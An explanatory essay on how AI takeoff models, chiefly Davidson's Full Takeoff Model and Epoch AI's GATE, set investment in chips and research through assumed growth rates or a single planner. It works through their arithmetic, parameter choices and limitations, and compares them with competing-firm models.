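# How AI takeoff models set investment: a single planner, assumed growth rates, or competing firms

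## What a takeoff model is and where investment enters it

A takeoff model is a set of equations that projects how fast artificial intelligence (AI) moves from automating some human work to automating all of it. A computer steps the equations forward through time to calculate when AI passes each milestone. Two detailed examples have online versions in which anyone can change the inputs. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, presented the Full Takeoff Model. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, presented the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Economists call a quantity "endogenous" when a model calculates it instead of taking it as an input, and GATE calculates investment in this way.

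The results show what follows if the model's assumptions hold. Epoch AI stresses that GATE's projections are not its own forecasts, and that the model is a better guide to broad patterns than to exact numbers.

Both models describe a loop that starts with money. Companies buy AI chips and pay researchers to design better chips and algorithms. Both kinds of spending raise effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Davidson's illustration, one arithmetic operation with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. Developers use part of their effective compute to train a system and the rest to run copies of it. They only need to train the system once, because they can then run as many copies as their chips allow.

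Training AI with more effective compute lets it do a larger share of the tasks people now do for pay. Davidson counts cognitive tasks, meaning any task that uses the brain or that a person could in principle do remotely. GATE ranks all tasks, cognitive and manual, on a single scale of difficulty. As AI takes over tasks, the economy produces more, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

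Two recent papers bear on how much takeoff speed depends on that last step, from output back to spending. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate this step from the narrower loop in which AI improves AI research directly. They ask when the narrower loop could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. Their rough answer is that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and it has been rising. While it stays below 15%, continued acceleration requires growing inputs, which somebody has to pay for. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026)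 reach a compatible result from growth theory. In their model, growth becomes explosive when the research and financing loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find, so the financing loop can make growth explosive where the research loop alone would not.

The part of a model that decides how much is spent on AI chips, training and research at each date is its investment rule.

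### The growth identity

One piece of arithmetic underlies both models:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Since the three quantities multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add, so it is easiest to count growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A quantity that grows tenfold in a year grows by 1 OOM, and one that doubles grows by about 0.3 OOMs.

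Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year (0.54 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023 (0.17 OOMs). For software, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability (0.78 OOMs). Together, these trends increase effective compute by about 1.5 OOMs, or roughly 31-fold, a year. This total is approximate because the trends cover different periods.

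Spending on the training run accounts for a little over a third of that growth. Money's total contribution is larger, because algorithms and chips improve only when someone pays for the research. An investment rule therefore affects all three terms of the identity, though it affects algorithms and chips only after a delay.

GATE models what money buys somewhat more realistically. Better algorithms raise the value of every chip already running, while better chip designs help only those who buy new chips. Chips also become more expensive the faster the world tries to expand its stock of them, because factories take years to build, so doubling the budget in a single year buys less than double the computation.

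### Arrival date and takeoff duration

"How fast is takeoff?" can mean two things. The arrival date is the year in which AI could first automate 100% of cognitive tasks. Takeoff duration is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%. (Some writers use "takeoff" for a later stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence.)

Davidson's definition of duration weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their workflows, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone now doing the work. Actual deployment could come much later. Davidson says the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars might meet a 5% threshold,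 and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

This example assumes that AI reaches the 20% mark when the largest training run has grown by 3 OOMs from today, and the 100% mark after another 4 OOMs. The first figure is only illustrative, and the second is Davidson's best guess. The example keeps software and chips improving at the rates above, together 0.95 OOMs a year, and varies only the spending on the training run.

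| Path of spending | Years until 20% | Takeoff duration (years) | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5-fold a year throughout | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Doubles today, then grows 3.5-fold a year | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Stays flat | 3.2 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Rises 20-fold before the 20% mark, then stays flat | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Stays flat until the 20% mark, then rises 20-fold by the 100% mark | 3.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

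The first two rows differ in the level of spending but not in its growth rate. A one-off doubling brings both milestones forward by about ten weeks without changing the takeoff's duration. The last two rows have the same total growth in spending and the same arrival date, but one takeoff lasts 50% longer than the other. This is because arrival depends on how much spending has grown by the end, while duration depends on how much of that growth happens after AI passes the 20% mark.

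In a real takeoff, the timing of spending would also shift the arrival date, because money spent early on research has longer to produce results and automation speeds up software and chip design partway through the gap. But the basic effect is present in Davidson's model, where spending on the largest training run equals the world's spending on AI computation multiplied by the fraction that goes to that run. If advanced AI turns out to be easy to build, the fraction will still be small when takeoff begins, and developers can cross much of the gap by raising it. If they have already raised it as far as it will go, they can't speed up takeoff this way.

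### Four investment rules

A modeller has to choose some rule for spending, and there are four main options.

| Investment rule | What decides AI spending at each date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth rates | The modeller writes down how fast spending, or its share of output, will rise | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model |
| Fixed share of output | Spending is a constant fraction of what the economy produces | The textbook Solow growth model |
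| Planner's optimum | One imagined decision-maker picks the spending path that maximises welfare | GATE |
| Equilibrium among firms | Each firm invests for its own profit, given prices or its rivals' choices | Neither takeoff model |

If spending is a fixed share of output, it grows as fast as output. With the economy growing at 3% a year, that adds about 0.01 OOMs a year to effective compute, compared with the 0.54 that rising training budgets add now. The result would be nearly the same as the "stays flat" row until automation sped up economic growth. Davidson assumes much faster spending growth, but his model also caps spending. For example, it limits spending on hardware research to 1% of world output. Once spending reaches a cap, it stays a fixed share of output.

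In economics, a planner is an imagined single decision-maker who allocates the whole economy's resources to maximise a stated measure of welfare. GATE's planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital for the benefit of one representative household, which stands in for everybody. This turns millions of separate decisions into one optimisation problem, and under certain conditions the solution matches what a market would do. *GATE* presents the planner as a benchmark for an economy with minimal frictions and distortions. Unlike a schedule of growth rates, a planner responds to returns, investing more when AI is expected to produce more. But the planner considers returns to society, regardless of which company earns them, while an actual company cares mainly about its own returns.

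The obvious alternative is "competitive equilibrium", but that phrase has two meanings, and they lead to different models.

In economics textbooks, "equilibrium" usually means a price-taking equilibrium. Firms and households each make their best choices at given prices, and all markets clear, meaning supply equals demand. No firm is large enough to move a price or to worry about any particular rival. Each invests until the last dollar earns just enough to cover its cost. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses an equilibrium with market-clearing prices to compare the private return on AI capacity with the return to society. Even in this relatively simple setting, the paper's conditions for an equilibrium to exist do not rule out more than one level of investment. A similar takeoff model might therefore give more than one projection from the same inputs.

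People who talk about competition in AI more often mean a strategic equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, in which a few firms each do their best given what the others do. A large firm has reason to hold back because it knows that its own orders push up the price of chips and its own new capacity pushes down the price of AI services. It also has reason to hurry, because a rival may get there first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing a risk of catastrophe. Each lab gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Adding labs makes each one race harder, assuming that the number of labs does not itself change the industry's total hazard at a given research effort. A price-taking model cannot produce that result, because its firms do not race each other.

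The papers on both takeoff models acknowledge what they leave out. *GATE* lists the omission of market structure and strategic behaviour as a significant limitation, and concedes that the planner "may mischaracterize the pace and pattern of AI progress". It uses a planner anyway to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". That is a fair defence, since many market structures are possible, but a single planner is also a choice, and a rather extreme one. Because of the omission, the current version of GATE does not produce wages, interest rates or other prices, which would be useful for checking the model against the world before its larger predictions can be tested. Versions with a market equilibrium come first in the paper's list of future work.

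Davidson's report describes its treatment of investment as "hacky assumptions" about how spending changes once the world notices AI's potential, and he has since called the absence of firms' profit incentives a significant weakness. He points out that if AI firms struggle to capture the value they create, they may fail to raise the money for much larger training runs even after investors have taken notice, and takeoff would be slower than his model projects. Rivalry could instead lead firms to spend heavily to get ahead of each other. Whether that shortens takeoff or only makes it start earlier depends on how much further spending can grow after AI passes the 20% mark. It is still unclear how much the projected arrival date and takeoff duration would change if several profit-seeking firms replaced Davidson's schedule and GATE's planner.

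## How Davidson's model sets spending by assumed growth rates

The Full Takeoff Model grew out of Bio Anchors, an earlier report in which Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could train AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Cotra estimated how much computation that would take, then projected spending, chip performance and algorithms forward until the largest training run was big enough. Davidson extended this into a model of takeoff in June 2023. He made progress in chips and algorithms depend on research spending, and let AI that can do part of the work speed up the rest. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the institute wrote the code and ran the simulations.

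Davidson had to specify research spending separately. He notes that the money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue, or from outside investors after an impressive demonstration. He models neither source and instead estimates how fast total research spending grows.

### Wake-up and the growth rates

The growth rates change at wake-up, when governments, technology companies and militaries realise what AI could be worth. In the model, this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, equates 6% with about $3 trillion a year of economic impact. Wake-up depends on what AI could do, so it can happen before anyone has earned that money. Profits or losses after wake-up don't change the growth rates.

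After wake-up, four things grow:

- World spending on computation grows at 22% a year, doubling about every three years.
- The fraction of the world's computation that goes to the largest training run doubles or triples each year until it reaches a cap.
- Hardware research inputs, meaning people and equipment, grow at 17% a year, up from about 4%.
- Software research labour grows at 25% a year, up from about 20%.

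These are continuous growth rates, which compound at every instant. A rate of 22% multiplies a quantity by e^0.22, or about 1.25, in a year. Dividing a continuous rate by 2.3 converts it to orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so 22% is a little under 0.1 OOMs a year.

The second item is vague because Davidson's figures for it are inconsistent. In the summary he writes that the fraction rises "by ~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)". But a continuous rate of 72% only doubles a quantity in a year, and tripling it takes 110%. His full *Takeoff speeds report* also gives two rates, 75% among the central estimates and 110% in the passage on how fast the fraction could rise. The summary seems to combine the two.

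Davidson bases the caps on rough arguments about what the world could afford. He thinks the largest training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computation in a year, for example 30% of it for four months. He limits total spending on computation to 10% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. About 60% of output now goes to wages, and he reasons that the world might pay a comparable share to rent chips that do the same work. He then lowers the figure to allow for other costs and for AI being cheaper than people. Together the two limits cap the largest training run at 1% of GWP, about $1 trillion. The cap on hardware research is 1% of GWP in the summary and 3% in the full report. In most simulations, AI can automate everything before training runs reach their limit.

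After wake-up, economic results affect these paths mainly through GWP. If automation raises GWP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on training also grows four percentage points faster. Davidson calls this conservative because, if chips were scarce, more than an equal share of the new AI labour would probably go to making them.

### Where the numbers came from

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson describes his growth rates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He looked for cases where an industry or research field grew quickly because someone badly wanted more of it.

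| Assumed rate | Growth rates Davidson compared it with |
|---|---|
| World spending on computation: 22% | Chip industry revenue, 6–18%; revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC, 14–29%; munitions output in the Second World War, mostly 20–45%; doubling the number of chip factories in the time it takes to build one (2–5 years), 14–35% |
| Fraction in the largest training run: 72% or 110% | The same fraction from 2012 to 2018, about 150% |
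| Hardware research: 17% | US defence research from 1950 to 1962, 15%; US space research from 1954 to 1966, 36%; research at the chip designer NVIDIA from 2016 to 2021, 19%; various other research fields, 2–10% |
| Software research: 25% | Estimated research inputs in three branches of machine learning from 2012 to 2020, 20–42% |

In estimating the growth of world spending on computation, Davidson gave little weight to the chip industry's revenue, because weak demand had held it back. He judged that the other three comparisons pointed to ranges of 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%, whose midpoints average 22%. He would be surprised by a true figure below 10% or above 40%. For the fraction devoted to a single training run, he chose a growth rate below the historical one, because spreading a run over more chips gets harder as the number of chips grows.

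Davidson chose comparisons that all concern how fast production or research can expand because he expects supply to limit investment after wake-up, however much people are willing to pay. When he was writing, nobody could have bought $100 billion of AI chips, since NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was only about $10 billion in 2022. For the same reason, he tries to leave price rises out of his figures. If the salaries of AI researchers double but their number stays the same, he counts no increase in investment.

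The best argument for an assumed growth rate is that if every company wants more chips than the factories can make, it hardly matters how much more each one wants. But this justifies only part of the rule, because a chip shortage doesn't determine when wake-up comes, or what share of its chips a company puts into one training run instead of using them to serve customers. Supply is also partly a choice, because a manufacturer builds a new factory only if it expects the orders to last.

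None of the four rates comes from a firm's profit calculation. Davidson comes closest in a footnote on research spending, where he reasons that if a developer is going to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run, it is worth spending $500 billion on research that doubles the computation each dollar buys. This reasoning holds for a single buyer who keeps the whole saving. It does not produce the 17% figure, and it does not account for rivals who could buy the better chips without having paid for the research.

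### The sum without AI automation

Before running any simulation, Davidson does a simple calculation of how long takeoff would last if people kept investing but never used AI to do any of the work. Effective compute would have to grow by 4 orders of magnitude to get from the 20% mark to the 100% mark.

Davidson first converts research spending into progress using a standard growth model, in which each doubling of cumulative research (all the research done so far) produces a fixed number of doublings in efficiency. For software that number is 1.25, so research growing at 25% a year improves algorithms by about 31% a year. The data on image recognition implied 2.5 doublings, but he halved this because he expected slower progress on AI that can do everything.

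For hardware the number is about 5, so chips would improve at more than 80% a year if cumulative research grew at 17%. But cumulative research responds slowly when annual research speeds up. Suppose this year's research equals 5% of all research so far. If annual research then starts growing at 17%, the cumulative total grows at 5% at first, at about 8% after five years and at just over 10% after eight. So Davidson has chip performance per dollar initially doubling every three years, a rate of 23%.

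In the full report, Davidson worries that this makes his forecast too slow, because annual spending might jump at wake-up before settling into steady growth. In the example above, doubling annual research would immediately raise growth in the cumulative total from 5% to 10%. A theory of firms' incentives might predict the size of such a jump, but a schedule of smooth growth rates leaves the jump out.

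The last ingredient is the fraction of the world's computation in the largest run. Davidson assumes that it can rise tenfold during takeoff, which covers 1 of the 4 OOMs. Software, chips and world spending have to cover the other three:

31% + 23% + 22% = 76% a year, or 0.33 OOMs a year

3 OOMs ÷ 0.33 OOMs a year ≈ 9 years

Davidson rounds 0.33 up to 0.4 and gets about 8 years. That is a large rounding, though chips improve faster over time. His two growth rates for the fraction don't affect this estimate, because the fraction reaches its cap in two or three years at either rate, long before takeoff ends.

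Spending on the training run supplies almost half the distance in the nine-year version. The rising fraction provides 1 OOM and the growth of world spending about 0.9. Changing these two assumptions shows which matters more:

| Assumption | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|
| World spending grows at 22%, and the fraction can rise tenfold | 9.1 |
| World spending grows at 10% | 10.8 |
| World spending grows at 40% | 7.3 |
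| The fraction is already at its cap | 12.1 |
| The fraction can rise a hundredfold | about 6 |

Even the extremes of Davidson's plausible range for world spending change the result by less than two years. How much the fraction could still grow matters more, and he was less sure of it. He estimated that, as of 2022, it could grow by another 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and that companies would raise it by about two by 2030. In his most extreme scenario, one buyer makes a deal for most of a year's output from TSMC or NVIDIA and trains a system with 100 times more computation than any before it.

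The calculation also assumes that the fraction's entire rise happens during takeoff. But wake-up comes at 6% and takeoff starts at 20%, so part of the rise will already be over when takeoff begins. If all of it were over, takeoff would last 12 years.

Despite the name, wake-up does not make spending on the largest training run grow faster than it did before. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, puts the contribution of higher spending at about 0.5 OOMs a year over the previous decade and about 0.3 during takeoff. Wake-up speeds up chip production and research, but the fraction soon reaches its cap, and the budget for the largest run can then grow only as fast as the world's total spending on computation. (Since 2023 training budgets have kept growing at roughly the earlier pace.)

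### The slower spending in Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors has no wake-up. In Cotra's central estimate, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years, a continuous rate of 28%, until it reaches 1% of US GDP, or about $200 billion, and then grows at 3%, in line with the economy. Chips and algorithms each also improve at about 28% a year.

Effective compute therefore grows at 84% a year at first, or 0.36 OOMs, slightly faster than the 0.33 in Davidson's sum. It slows to 0.26 OOMs a year once spending reaches its limit. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that 4 OOMs would take 11 years at the first pace and 15 at the second. Davidson gets a shorter takeoff because the fraction rises quickly after wake-up and spending keeps growing at 22% well past $200 billion. His ceiling is 1% of world output, about four times Cotra's.

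Davidson estimates that faster growth in the share of world output spent on training brings the arrival date forward by about two years. The other main change, letting AI speed up research and the economy before full automation, brings it forward by about six. Other changes push the date back, and overall it moves from 2050 to 2044 on his central assumptions.

### How automation shortens takeoff

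When AI takes over half the tasks in an activity, the people who did them can move to the other half. That puts twice as many people on each remaining task, so output at least doubles. AI can also do its half in much greater volume than people did, which Davidson estimates could raise output as much as eightfold. If AI automates 20% of tasks, the gain is between 1.25-fold and twofold. In research, these gains multiply the gains from spending. If human effort doubles and AI makes that effort twice as productive, total research input quadruples.

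The full simulation includes bottlenecks that the simple sum ignores, so human investment alone gives a takeoff of about 12 years on Davidson's best-guess inputs. Automation cuts this to about 5 years. For the central scenario, an appendix to the full report gives 14 years without automation and 5 years with it. Davidson concludes that automation speeds up takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 across all the scenarios.

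The *Takeoff speeds report* also has a simplified calculation of when automation starts to matter more than the assumed growth in spending. With f as the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs, it gives world output as:

GWP = capital^0.5 × labour^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × effective compute^(0.5 × f)

Growth in effective compute therefore adds 0.5 × f times its own rate to GWP growth, and the model adds the same amount to spending growth. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, this addition equals the assumed 22% when f is about 0.45. So rising human investment remains the larger source of spending growth until AI has automated nearly half of all cognitive tasks. For chip and software research, the threshold is lower, at about 25%. Bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do would raise both thresholds somewhat.

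A mistake in the growth rates therefore matters most before takeoff and early in it. By the end, the model's own feedback loops drive most of the change.

Davidson tested the model's sensitivity by moving each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. None of the seven inputs that mattered most for takeoff speed was a growth rate of spending. The top two were the effective compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation. This is evidence against expecting a new investment rule to change takeoff speed much. But the first of those inputs works partly through spending, because it affects how much the fraction can still rise when takeoff begins. The test also only compares faster and slower versions of the same schedule. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objected that an input's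 importance may depend on the default values of all the others. The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it would have predicted the next ten years.

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges, a Monte Carlo analysis that gives a distribution of results. The published results differ slightly from page to page. The summary's table and text give different figures, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the model's equations, gives a longer median takeoff and a median arrival date of 2045 instead of 2043.

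| Estimate of takeoff duration, in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, table in Davidson's summary | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Monte Carlo, text of Davidson's summary | 0.8 | 3 | 11 |
| Monte Carlo, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* | – | 3.6 | – |
| Davidson's own judgement in the summary | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The median is shorter than the 5 years of the best-guess run for two reasons. Davidson redrew any inputs implying that the AI of the time could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

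The random draws cover uncertainty about spending, and if one kind of investment grows quickly in a given run, the others usually do too. But spending follows a preset schedule in every run, so the range of 0.8 to 12.5 years includes no case in which companies cut back because returns disappoint. Davidson informally widened this range for his own estimate. His main reasons were possible sudden jumps in AI's abilities and delays in putting AI to use, and firms' incentives were not among them.

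### Why harder tasks bring investment forward

A critic who went through the model's code in 2023 found that wake-up, the point when investors take notice, comes sooner if the hardest cognitive tasks are estimated to need far more computation to automate, while the estimate for the easiest 20% stays the same. This is odd, because one would expect such a change to make investors take notice no earlier than before.

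The cause is the curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can perform. Users set only the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between that and the requirement for 20%, and a formula fills in the rest. The formula spaces the requirements below 20% in proportion to that gap, so a wider gap spreads them further apart too. The table gives the effective compute required, in arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms.

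| Share of cognitive tasks | Davidson's best guess | Full automation 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

AI now needs about a twelfth of the computation to reach 5%, just below the wake-up threshold. When the critic ran this case, AI reached 6% about two and a half years earlier, and the surge in investment also came earlier.

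Davidson chose the formula for a practical reason. In an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he says he would have guessed that the gap from 1% to 20% is at least as wide as the gap from 20% to 100%, but the model makes it only half as wide. In some scenarios, using his guess would imply that the AI of 2022 could already automate much more than 1% of cognitive tasks, which was inconsistent with its revenues.

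The critic's fix was to tie the early requirements to the 20% mark alone, so that making the final tasks harder doesn't change the date of wake-up. This new formula solves the part of the problem that comes from the curve. But the threshold still makes the curve's shape matter far more than it otherwise would, because four growth rates change at a single point. The date of that point depends on the part of the curve below 20%, where Davidson had little evidence.

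The result of a second test is harder to justify. The critic kept the 20% requirement at 10^32 and assumed that an algorithmic trick would then bring full automation almost immediately. Investors should find this prospect extremely attractive, since AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work would be a short step from AI that can do everything. Yet wake-up comes three years later than before in Davidson's model, while with the repaired curve its date stays the same.

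Investors don't look ahead in either version. They respond to the 6% of tasks that AI can do now and ignore how close AI might be to doing the other 94%, or how valuable that might be. A company deciding whether to build a larger data centre would consider both. It would have reason to spend before AI reached any particular threshold if full automation looked close, and less reason to hurry if the last tasks looked a thousand times harder.

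## How GATE has a planner choose investment

Unlike Davidson's investors, the planner in GATE knows the whole future in advance. At the start of 2025, it chooses how much the world will spend on chips, research and ordinary capital in every later year to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Because the planner understands AI's potential from the start, GATE doesn't need a later point at which investors recognize it.

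### What the planner maximises

Epoch AI built GATE on the Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans model, a standard tool for working out how much a society should save. In *GATE*, the planner maximises this quantity, added up over all future time:

welfare = ∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t. The fraction converts consumption into utility, the model's measure of how well off a person is. The first term makes later utility count for less. Its discount rate β is 5% a year by default, and population growth g, 0.25%, is subtracted because the household gains members whose utility also counts. With these values, utility ten years from now counts 62% as much as the same utility today.

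The remaining symbol, η, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call it risk aversion, because someone who benefits little from extra money also has little reason to gamble for it. At the default of 1.45, doubling a person's consumption makes the next dollar worth 37% as much to them.

This choice also limits how much utility higher consumption can add. With today's consumption set to 1, consuming ten times as much adds 1.43 units of utility a year, a hundred times as much adds 1.94, and no increase adds more than 2.22. So the planner cares far more about reaching tenfold consumption soon than about going well beyond it later.

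Suppose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ten years and then jump tenfold. Cutting consumption by a third for one year lowers utility by 0.44 units, while a year of tenfold consumption a decade from now adds 0.89 units after discounting. The planner would therefore accept the cut if it brought the jump forward by more than about six months.

There is a force pulling the other way. A standard result for this kind of objective gives the return that the planner demands before it gives up consumption now:

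required return = β + η × growth in consumption per person

The planner requires a return of about 9% to invest when consumption grows at 3% a year, and 34% when it grows at 20%, because people who will soon be much richer have little reason to save. When GATE's planner invests heavily at the start of a boom, it expects returns even higher than the required return.

### What the planner can buy

Each year the planner divides world output, initially $110 trillion, among five uses: consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Total spending can't exceed that year's output because there is nobody outside the world economy to borrow from, so any surge in AI spending has to come immediately out of consumption or ordinary investment. The planner also splits effective compute between training AI and running it, and assigns people and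 AI copies to tasks.

Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, so the planner must keep buying them just to stand still. Research has a longer-lasting effect, which follows the same equation for hardware and software:

growth in efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × remaining room

The constant θ is set so that the equation matches recent progress. The exponent λ is 0.14 by default, so extra research spending speeds up progress only slightly. Doubling the initial $100 billion a year of spending on hardware research raises the growth of chip efficiency from 27.5% to about 30%. Doubling the initial $5 billion of spending on software research raises software growth from 70% to 77%.

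Epoch AI multiplied two numbers to get 0.14. The first, 0.4, is an estimate of how research labour affected progress on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data. The second, 0.35, represents how much extra money increases research labour. A chess program is thin evidence for the whole chip industry, though Epoch AI says in the paper that it anchors only weakly to Stockfish.

The exponent φ makes ideas harder to find as technology improves. After a tenfold improvement, the same budget produces 16% slower growth in hardware and 52% slower growth in software. The last term, remaining room, starts at 1 and falls to zero as efficiency approaches a physical or mathematical limit. The default limits are 100,000 times today's efficiency for chips and 10,000 times for software.

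In GATE, computation used for training adds to a running total that does not depreciate, and this total determines what AI can do. AI can also take on harder tasks by running for longer, which by default can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of extra training computation. The tasks that depend on this take more computation to run.

In GATE, AI can do 10% of all tasks at the start, including work computers already do. With the default values, that share does not rise until the training total has grown about 230-fold. Each further tenfold increase then adds about 15% of tasks. Going from 20% to 100% takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude, while Davidson's best guess is 4 for cognitive tasks alone.

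### What it costs to expand quickly

If chips had a fixed price, the planner could buy as many as it liked in the first year. GATE prevents this with an adjustment cost, an extra charge that rises with the speed of expansion. With the default values, the formula simplifies to:

spending on chips = V × ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

V is what the existing stock of chips would cost at the normal price, and x is the year's new chips as a fraction of that stock. The 2 is a timescale in years, based on how long it takes to build a chip factory. The power of 4 is a judgement by Epoch AI, which used a square for ordinary capital, as economists usually do, and a higher power for chips because their supply chain is hard to expand.

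| New chips in a year, relative to the existing stock | Average price, relative to normal | Price of the last chip, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (enough to replace losses) | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |
| 500% | 366 | 1,331 |

By comparison, adding 50% to the stock of ordinary capital in one year costs only a quarter more than the normal price.

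In GATE, spending sixteen times as much on very large chip orders buys only about twice as many chips. With the model's default starting values, raising chip spending from $200 billion a year, roughly the actual level in 2024, to $25 trillion would buy a little over four times as many. Comparisons between GATE's spending and another model's have to account for this, because most of the extra money goes toward getting chips quickly.

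The penalty falls quickly once the stock has grown. If the planner spent $25 trillion on chips in one year, the same number of chips would cost less than $0.5 trillion the next, because they would be a much smaller addition to the stock. In effect, the stock of chips stands in for the factories that make them. The planner therefore has another reason to start early, since a big first order makes every later one cheaper. A real chip buyer gets this benefit only if its order leads a manufacturer to build another factory, and then its rivals can buy from that factory too.

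### Why the planner spends early

In the first years, extra AI spending earns very little, because AI can't take on new tasks until the training total has grown 230-fold. The planner spends anyway because this brings forward the date when AI can do much more.

*AI and explosive growth redux*, by GATE co-authors Potlogea and Ho (2025), explains the scale of the spending by the size of the world's wage bill, roughly $50 trillion a year. AI that could do every job would capture much of that. If spending now makes full automation arrive one month sooner, the gain is about $4 trillion, rising to $25 trillion if it arrives six months sooner.

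This argument applies more obviously to a company than to a planner. If AI replaced every worker and produced the same output, its owners would collect the $50 trillion but society would be no richer. The planner gains only from extra output. However, GATE's production function implies that adding a digital workforce as large as the human one, and able to do every task, would raise world output by 57%, or about $63 trillion a year at today's scale. So $50 trillion is a reasonable guide to society's gain too, but only because AI adds to the workforce instead of just replacing it.

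The planner also discounts the gain because it comes later. Suppose full automation is ten years away and consumption grows at 3% a year until then. At the planner's required return, $50 trillion at that date is worth about $20 trillion today, so spending $25 trillion now pays off only if it brings the date forward by at least 15 months. Faster growth before then would raise the required return, but it would also make the economy much larger by the time AI expands it. Partial automation pays back some of the money before full automation arrives.

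None of this explains why the planner doesn't wait a few years and then spend heavily. Waiting looks attractive for chips because, three years from now, a dollar spent then would provide nearly six times as much working computing power as a dollar spent today. Only about 40% of the chips bought today would still be in use, and a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much computing power.

Several features of the model outweigh this. Computation used in training counts towards the total for ever, even after the chips have failed. A larger stock of chips makes the next order cheaper. Research is especially hard to postpone, because spending ten times as much in a year speeds up progress by only 38%, far too little to make up for a year without any.

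The planner divides money among uses and years so that no change would raise welfare. On the best path, the last dollar spent on chips this year adds as much to welfare as the last dollar spent on research ten years from now or on consumption today.

### How a computer finds the best path

No formula gives this path directly, so a computer searches for it with gradient descent, a family of methods that developers also use to train neural networks. In each simulated year, the planner makes five independent choices, which determine how it divides output among its five uses and compute between training and running AI. The program optimises over 160 years, so the plan consists of 800 numbers, but it typically reports only the first 80 years.

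The program starts with a guess for all 800 numbers, calculates welfare, and works out how a small change in each number would affect it. It then adjusts each number in the direction that raises welfare, and repeats this until the improvements become negligible or it reaches a set number of steps. It doesn't have to search for the best way to spread workers and AI copies across tasks, because that follows from the other choices.

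A search like this can stop at a plan that no small change would improve, even when a very different plan would be better. To catch such cases, the program also solves a simpler version in which the planner makes one set of choices for each broad phase of automation. If the simpler plan gives higher welfare, the main plan is not the best one. Epoch AI still warns that some results may be optimisation errors, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

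The method depends on perfect foresight. The planner knows how much computation full automation needs, how well research will pay off and where the physical limits lie. It commits to all 160 years at once and learns nothing on the way. Epoch AI's own range for the computation needed runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, yet the planner acts as though it knew the answer was 10^36.5. An investor with the same range in mind would have to worry that a data centre built for 2030 might be a hundred million times too small. (GATE has an optional setting for this kind of uncertainty.)

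### Why Epoch AI used a planner

Besides avoiding a choice of market structure, Epoch AI used a single planner mainly for simplicity. With one planner, the program has a single quantity to maximize. Several competing firms would have no shared quantity to maximize, because each firm's best plan depends on the others' plans. The program would have to solve a similar problem for each firm repeatedly until no firm could do better by changing its plan, and it might find several equilibria or none.

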